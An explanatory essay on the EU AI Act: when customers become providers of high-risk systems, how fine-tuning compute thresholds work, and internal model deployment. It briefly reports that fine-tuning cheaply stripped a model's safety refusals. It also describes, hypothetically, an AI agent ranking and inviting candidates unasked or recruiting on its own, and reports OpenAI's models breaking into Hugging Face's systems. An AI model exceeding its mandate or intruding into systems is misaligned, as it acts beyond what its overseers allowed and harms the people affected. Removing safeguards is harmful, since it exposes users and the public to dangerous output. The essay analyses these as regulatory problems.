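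The retailer might instead use the vendor's own configuration screen to change the weights the tool gives different criteria and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This can change who gets an interview as much as retraining does. But a vendor that provides these settings has presumably foreseen that customers will change them, so the retailer's case for remaining a deployer is strongest in this variant. The presumption is weaker at extreme settings. If the vendor tested only moderate weights and the retailer gives 90% of the score to uninterrupted employment, which could disadvantage women who have taken time off to care for children, the vendor's assessment offers little protection.

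Finally, the vendor may replace the underlying language model with a newer version that significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Schnurr asks whether this is a substantial modification. It may well be if the vendor's assessment did not provide for the change. Either way, the retailer should remain a deployer, because Article 25(1) concerns changes that a deployer or other third party makes itself. The vendor is already the provider and must carry out any new assessment. The answer might be different if the vendor let customers choose among several models and the retailer picked one that the vendor had never assessed.

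Many small updates could together transform a system without any one of them being a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessment of their cumulative effect, but acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden.

A system's behaviour can also change when nobody modifies it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its risk estimate under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The alarm system now receives scores with a different meaning and may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. Article 25 does not clearly make the hospital a provider unless the connected systems together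 count as a new AI system that the hospital has put into service under its own name.

### A general-purpose assistant in the HR department

The third trigger, a change of purpose, matters most for general-purpose systems. In Schnurr's example, a company licenses a chat assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has given the assistant a purpose listed in Annex III without making any technical changes to it. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c).

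Now suppose the company offers the assistant to all its employees as a general aid. The HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider. The same uncertainty applies to a university whose teachers use the assistant to draft exam questions and model answers but grade the students' papers by hand. If the threshold is low, many ordinary deployers will become providers, which Schnurr thinks would conflict with the Act's risk-based approach.

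Article 6(3) partly separates these uses. A system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. Summarising a CV or drafting exam questions could qualify. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects such as their performance at work. A table comparing five applicants' strengths is much closer to profiling than a summary of one applicant's career, so HR staff who ask for comparisons make the company more likely to lose the exception.

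### Can employees change the purpose without permission?

Suppose the company's policy forbids using the assistant in recruitment, and a recruiter does so anyway. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use intended by the provider, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The recruiter has changed none of these. A customer must still be able to give a system a new purpose, because a strict reading of the definition, under which no customer could, would make Article 25(1)(c) pointless. Presumably a customer does this by acting much as a provider does, for example by building a hiring tool or instructing staff to use the assistant for hiring.

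A company probably does not become a provider just because one recruiter secretly uses an AI system in a way the company forbids. The European Commission distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) treats as use outside that purpose. If every misuse changed the intended purpose, there would be no difference between the two.

The drawback of that view is that candidates may miss out on a job because of an AI system's ranking, even though nobody has assessed the system for hiring and the company has none of a high-risk deployer's duties. A company could also benefit from not finding out what its staff do. The argument for treating the company as a provider is therefore stronger once managers know about the practice and tolerate it, or set targets that recruiters can meet only with the assistant's help. At that point the company has in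 effect adopted the new purpose, whatever its written policy. The Act sets no threshold for this gradual change through everyday use, and Schnurr asks the Commission to address it.

An AI agent can take on a high-risk task that no employee chose. Schnurr describes an assistant that can plan, use external tools and act across an organisation's information systems. If a manager asks it to fill a warehouse vacancy by Friday, it might collect the applications, rank them and invite the top three, although the manager never asked for a ranking. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases because it assumes that somebody decided to use the system for the high-risk purpose. The manager in this example did at least decide to use the agent for recruitment. It is harder to say who is responsible if the manager only asks the agent to reduce staff shortages and it starts recruiting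 on its own.

### What if the assistant was high-risk all along?

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines could change whether many customers become providers. The Commission proposes that a general-purpose system should count as high-risk if its materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the seller's advertisements show recruiters using the system.

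Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that have not been classified as high-risk. If a seller markets its assistant for every department and excludes no uses, then under paragraph 12 of the draft the assistant is already high-risk and hiring is already among its intended purposes. A retailer that uses it to compare candidates has not changed the assistant's intended purpose. The retailer would remain a deployer, with the duties of Article 26, while the seller would be responsible for the conformity assessment and a provider's other duties. This is an inference from the draft and Article 25; the Commission does not draw it in the draft's general principles.

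The inference is uncertain because "classified" could refer to the seller's own classification. If it does, and a seller wrongly treats its assistant as an ordinary system, its customers could become providers under Article 25(1)(c). Article 6 seems to count against that reading, since a system that meets its conditions is high-risk whatever the seller thinks. The retailer would still be using a high-risk system that nobody had assessed and that probably came without proper instructions for hiring.

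Paragraph 12 would also be less help to the company that builds a CV-ranking tool on the assistant, because that company may have developed a new AI system and put it into service under its own name. That would make it a provider under the basic definition in Article 3(3), even if Article 25 does not apply.

Sellers can avoid this result by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials. A customer that then uses the assistant for hiring changes its purpose and becomes the provider. If the exclusion is clear enough, it also relieves the seller of the duty to help the new provider under Article 25(2). The customer would then have to document and assess a system whose inner workings it may know little about. For a company choosing an assistant for its HR department, the seller's usage policy may therefore matter more than the product's technical features.

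### The missing guidelines

The European Commission published the draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expected the final version by the end of the year. It does not seem to have appeared as of 6 December 2026.

In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission also promised separate guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the AI value chain under Article 25 and on substantial modification. Neither set seems to be out yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 24 November 2026) reports a consultation on the template for fundamental rights impact assessments but mentions no new guidelines on classification, Article 25 or substantial modification. The Commission could still narrow or drop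 paragraph 12 before it adopts the classification guidelines, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

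## Does fine-tuning a model turn a deployer into a provider?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change how it behaves. A bank might train a language model on its old brochures to teach it the house style, or on past loan files to predict who will repay. The bank could thereby become the provider of a new AI system under Article 3(3), a high-risk AI system under Article 25, or a new general-purpose AI model, and each has its own test. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that a system and the model inside it can have different providers, so the bank may be responsible for only one of them.

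### A new system under the bank's own name

Paragraph 11 of the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 gives the example of a company that modifies another provider's generative AI system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The company becomes the provider of the new system, while the original provider remains responsible for the original. The example sets no minimum amount of training, so on its face, fine-tuning on a few hundred brochures is enough.

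The name does matter, because Article 3(3) requires a provider to act under its own name or trademark. Suppose the bank fine-tunes a writing assistant through the vendor's settings page, and employees still log in to the vendor's product under the vendor's name. The example doesn't fit that case, and the bank can argue that it remains a deployer. If the bank relaunches the assistant as its own "BankWriter", it is probably a provider.

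A bank that builds its own drafting tool around a bare model is the provider of that tool, whether or not it fine-tuned the model.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

According to recital 97 of the Act, general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act does not specify when the person who does this becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a test for the "downstream modifier", meaning someone other than the original provider who alters the model. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is that capable if its training took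 more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The Commission uses compute, the number of operations that training requires, as an indication of whether a change is significant. Whoever modifies a model is likely to be a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Modifiers often don't know the original figure. If they cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed number:

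- For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The Commission uses 10²³ as its rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose at all.

These substitutes are usually lower than the real threshold, because most models took more compute to train than the minimum for their class. If a laboratory keeps its training figures secret, customers who fine-tune its models are therefore slightly more likely to become providers.

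It may also be unclear who modified the model. Many laboratories let customers upload examples but run the fine-tuning on their own servers, so the customer never holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The European Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the laboratory counts as the modifier, the change is part of its existing model's lifecycle, and the bank has none of the duties of a model provider, however much data it uploads.

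Under recital 109, a modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. To meet these duties, it must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the modified model is presumed to have systemic risk too. Its new provider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

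The guidelines are not binding on courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025 and lists no revised version, so the one-third threshold seems unchanged as of 6 December 2026. Enforcement has begun. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

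### How much training is a third?

For large language models of the usual design, the European Commission accepts this approximation of training compute: compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it is trained on. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the weights.

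Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which the bank fine-tunes on 100 million tokens of its own documents, or about 75 million words:

- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- One-third threshold: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- The bank's fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The bank's compute is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. Training three times on the same documents would triple the compute, since the Commission counts repeated passes, but the bank would still be below by a factor of almost 17,000. If the bank knew nothing about the original training and had to use the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10²², it would be about 800 times below. The Commission allows estimates to be off by 30%, which makes no difference here.

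The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. To reach the threshold, the bank would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the model was originally trained on. No bank has that much text of its own. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the threshold at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking", since companies may use more compute for modifications in future.

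### Marketing drafts and credit scores

Suppose the bank does this fine-tuning on two copies of the same model, using the same number of tokens for each. It trains one on old brochures to help employees draft marketing texts, and the other on past loan files to score applicants.

| Does the bank become the provider of... | Marketing drafts | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| a new AI system? | Yes, if it uses its own name | Yes, if it uses its own name |
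| a high-risk AI system? | No | Yes |
| a new general-purpose AI model? | No | No |

For the marketing tool, being a provider adds little. Article 50(2) requires the bank to ensure that the tool marks generated text in a machine-readable way, unless the tool only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the employee typed. A bank that thinks it is only a deployer could easily overlook this duty.

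The bank is the provider of the credit-scoring tool, a high-risk system, if it built the tool around a bare model, because it then developed the system itself. It is also the provider if it adapted a general-purpose assistant that was not high-risk, because it changed the assistant's purpose under Article 25. If it fine-tuned a scoring system it had bought, it becomes the provider only if the fine-tuning is a substantial modification.

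From December 2027, providers of such systems must declare the accuracy that users can expect. This is particularly difficult for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning the same model again with the same method can produce a model that behaves differently. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) interprets the declared accuracy of a regularly retrained system as a property of the training recipe, since tests on one version do not show how accurate the next will be. Under this interpretation, the bank would fine-tune several times and report the spread of results. The Act does not prescribe how to measure accuracy, so other interpretations are possible, but this one fits the rule that a provider can plan later retraining in its initial assessment.

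The two tools involved the same amount of compute but have very different legal consequences because the bank uses them for different purposes. A prompt alone could also have made the bank the provider of a high-risk system, as in Schnurr's example of the recruiting tool. The marketing tool could become high-risk without further training if the bank began using it to decide which customers are creditworthy enough for a pre-approved loan.

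### The case for counting compute

The European Commission wanted a test that the many companies concerned could easily apply. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, and a company can estimate it before training. It could test capabilities only after training, when it might already have breached its duties. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat companies differently depending on the size of the model they chose.

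A high threshold also spares small firms. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that many different kinds of developers modify models, and that regulating them directly could be impractical and stifle innovation. They expect that the original developers will need to be regulated, including through measures against risky modifications, and would add targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen presented the guidelines as giving legal certainty to everyone "from start-ups to major developers", as EUbusiness reported in *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

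The argument about small firms is weaker for models without systemic risk. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, call the duties "manageable" because they amount to documentation of the modification that most companies need anyway. If so, a lower threshold would not have added much work. The better argument for the higher threshold is certainty, since even light duties are a burden for a company that can't tell whether it has them.

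### Cheap changes with large effects

The main objection is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. Endal and colleagues point out that the threshold may miss such changes, and report that the AI Office has acknowledged this. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to acquire chemical weapons until a modifier trains it to answer. They cite experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, and others in which fine-tuning unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards.

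These findings are a serious problem for the threshold but less so for the guidelines as a whole. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, and using a third of the compute is only an indication of that. Someone who removes the safeguards from a model with systemic risk has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly, and so could be a provider even if the training could run on a laptop and fell far below the threshold.

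The underlying test also has a gap for less powerful models. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so it is not presumed to have systemic risk. Removing its refusals would make it more dangerous, but not necessarily more general or more capable, since it may already have been able to give dangerous answers. None of the Commission's three criteria clearly covers this. If the bank's training on brochures accidentally weakened the model's refusals, the bank would probably not become the model's provider. Protection would then have to come mainly from the rules on systems and prohibited uses.

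The Commission's flexibility also removes some of the certainty that the compute threshold was supposed to provide. Endal and colleagues describe two ways companies can respond. A cautious company documents every modification as if it were a provider. A pragmatic one assumes that it has no duties unless its modification reaches the threshold or clearly changes the model's behaviour, generality or risks, and it must be ready to justify that assumption. For the bank's brochures, the pragmatic approach seems safe.

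### Sorting changes by type

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg sort modifications by type and propose a hybrid test that combines type with compute. As Endal and colleagues summarize it, changes that leave the model's weights alone are usually insubstantial, such as adjusting how random the answers are, writing special instructions for a chatbot, or letting it look up the company's documents. Fine-tuning counts as substantial, as do changing the model's architecture, manipulating its parameters to defeat its safeguards, and distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

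If all fine-tuning were substantial, the bank would become a model provider by training on its brochures. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) includes a distinction in Hacker and Holweg's categories that the other summary leaves out, which is that only major fine-tuning is substantial and minor fine-tuning is not. This distinction gives the bank a more sensible result, but it requires a way to tell minor from major fine-tuning, and compute is an obvious candidate. The type of modification is also an imperfect guide to risk. A chatbot that can look up every customer's loan file may be more dangerous than one that has only learned the bank's writing style.

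Considering the type of change is most useful where compute is misleading. Distillation can give a small model many of a large model's abilities, yet the European Commission lets developers leave out the compute that went into the larger model when estimating the smaller one's cumulative compute. A test that also included the method of modification would at least flag such models for closer examination.

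### Would companies prompt instead of fine-tune?

If training triggers duties and prompting does not, companies may prefer to prompt. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It suggests that a deployer might tune its prompts rather than the model, so that it can argue that it made no substantial modification. Companies have a financial incentive to do this, as compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, according to estimates the paper cites. But the paper acknowledges that there is little documented avoidance of the Act so far, and its account of prompting is a hypothesis.

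The hypothesis seems unlikely to matter much for general-purpose models. A bank whose fine-tuning is 50,000 times below the threshold has nothing to gain from avoiding it. Prompting instead of fine-tuning would not help a bank that turns a general-purpose assistant into a credit-scoring tool, because the new purpose alone makes the bank a provider.

Changing prompts instead of retraining is a more promising strategy for a company that has bought a high-risk system and wants to alter it. But rewriting the model's instructions can be a substantial modification, just as retraining can. The company would be relying on regulators to notice new weights more readily than new prompts, which they may well do, since retraining leaves clearer traces.

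A company could also exploit the threshold by dividing up the work. If one firm modifies a model using 30% of the original compute and a second firm then adds another 30%, neither has used a third, although the model has changed considerably. The Commission does not explain whether the second firm should measure its compute against that of the original model or the modified one, or whether the two amounts should be added together. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal study, also identifies fine-tuning along the value chain as a possible loophole.

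### Where does the model end?

All these tests assume that one can tell a change to a model from a change to the system around it. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of "model" and "system" are often inconsistent. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

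This would settle many cases. The bank's prompts and document database belong to the system, and its fine-tuned weights belong to the model. Banks often fine-tune with an "adapter", a small set of extra trained weights that they load alongside the unchanged original model. Because it consists of trained weights, an adapter presumably belongs to the model, even though the bank can remove it like any other component.

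In the Commission's example in paragraph 11, a company modifies a *system* with new training data, but training changes the model inside the system. The same act can therefore make the bank the provider of a new system and leave the original laboratory as the provider of the model. This is consistent if the tests apply to different things, but it makes blame harder to assign. If the bank's assistant starts insulting customers, the cause might be the laboratory's training, the bank's fine-tuning or a badly written prompt. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court held the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat responsible for obscene output because parts of the app outside the underlying model had elicited it.

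### Models that stay inside the company

Under Recital 97, the model duties should not apply to a company that does enough training to become a model provider if it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. The European Commission likewise treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

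If a bank had enough text to fine-tune the model on 6 trillion tokens, it could probably rely on the recital as long as it used the model only to draft marketing brochures. The brochures eventually reach customers, so this use may not be "purely internal", but the bank can lend money without using AI to draft them. The bank could not rely on the recital if it used the model for credit scoring, because a refusal affects the applicant's rights.

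"Essential" is harder to apply to a coding assistant for the engineers who maintain the bank's payment app. Hardly any such tool is essential if the word means that the bank could not offer payments without it, but many are if a direct contribution to the service is enough. The condition on rights also protects employees, so a model that selects people for redundancy would fail it even if nobody outside the bank saw the output.

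A more basic objection to the Commission's view comes from Article 3, which defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market. A bank that keeps a model to itself has not obviously supplied it to anyone. Recitals help to interpret the articles but cannot override them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would cover internal use, along with objections such as the exemption for scientific research and development. The issue is more urgent for AI laboratories than for banks. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises it after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in that incident.

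Even where recital 97 applies, it removes only the duties for models. The bank would still have to comply with the rules for any AI system it built around the model.
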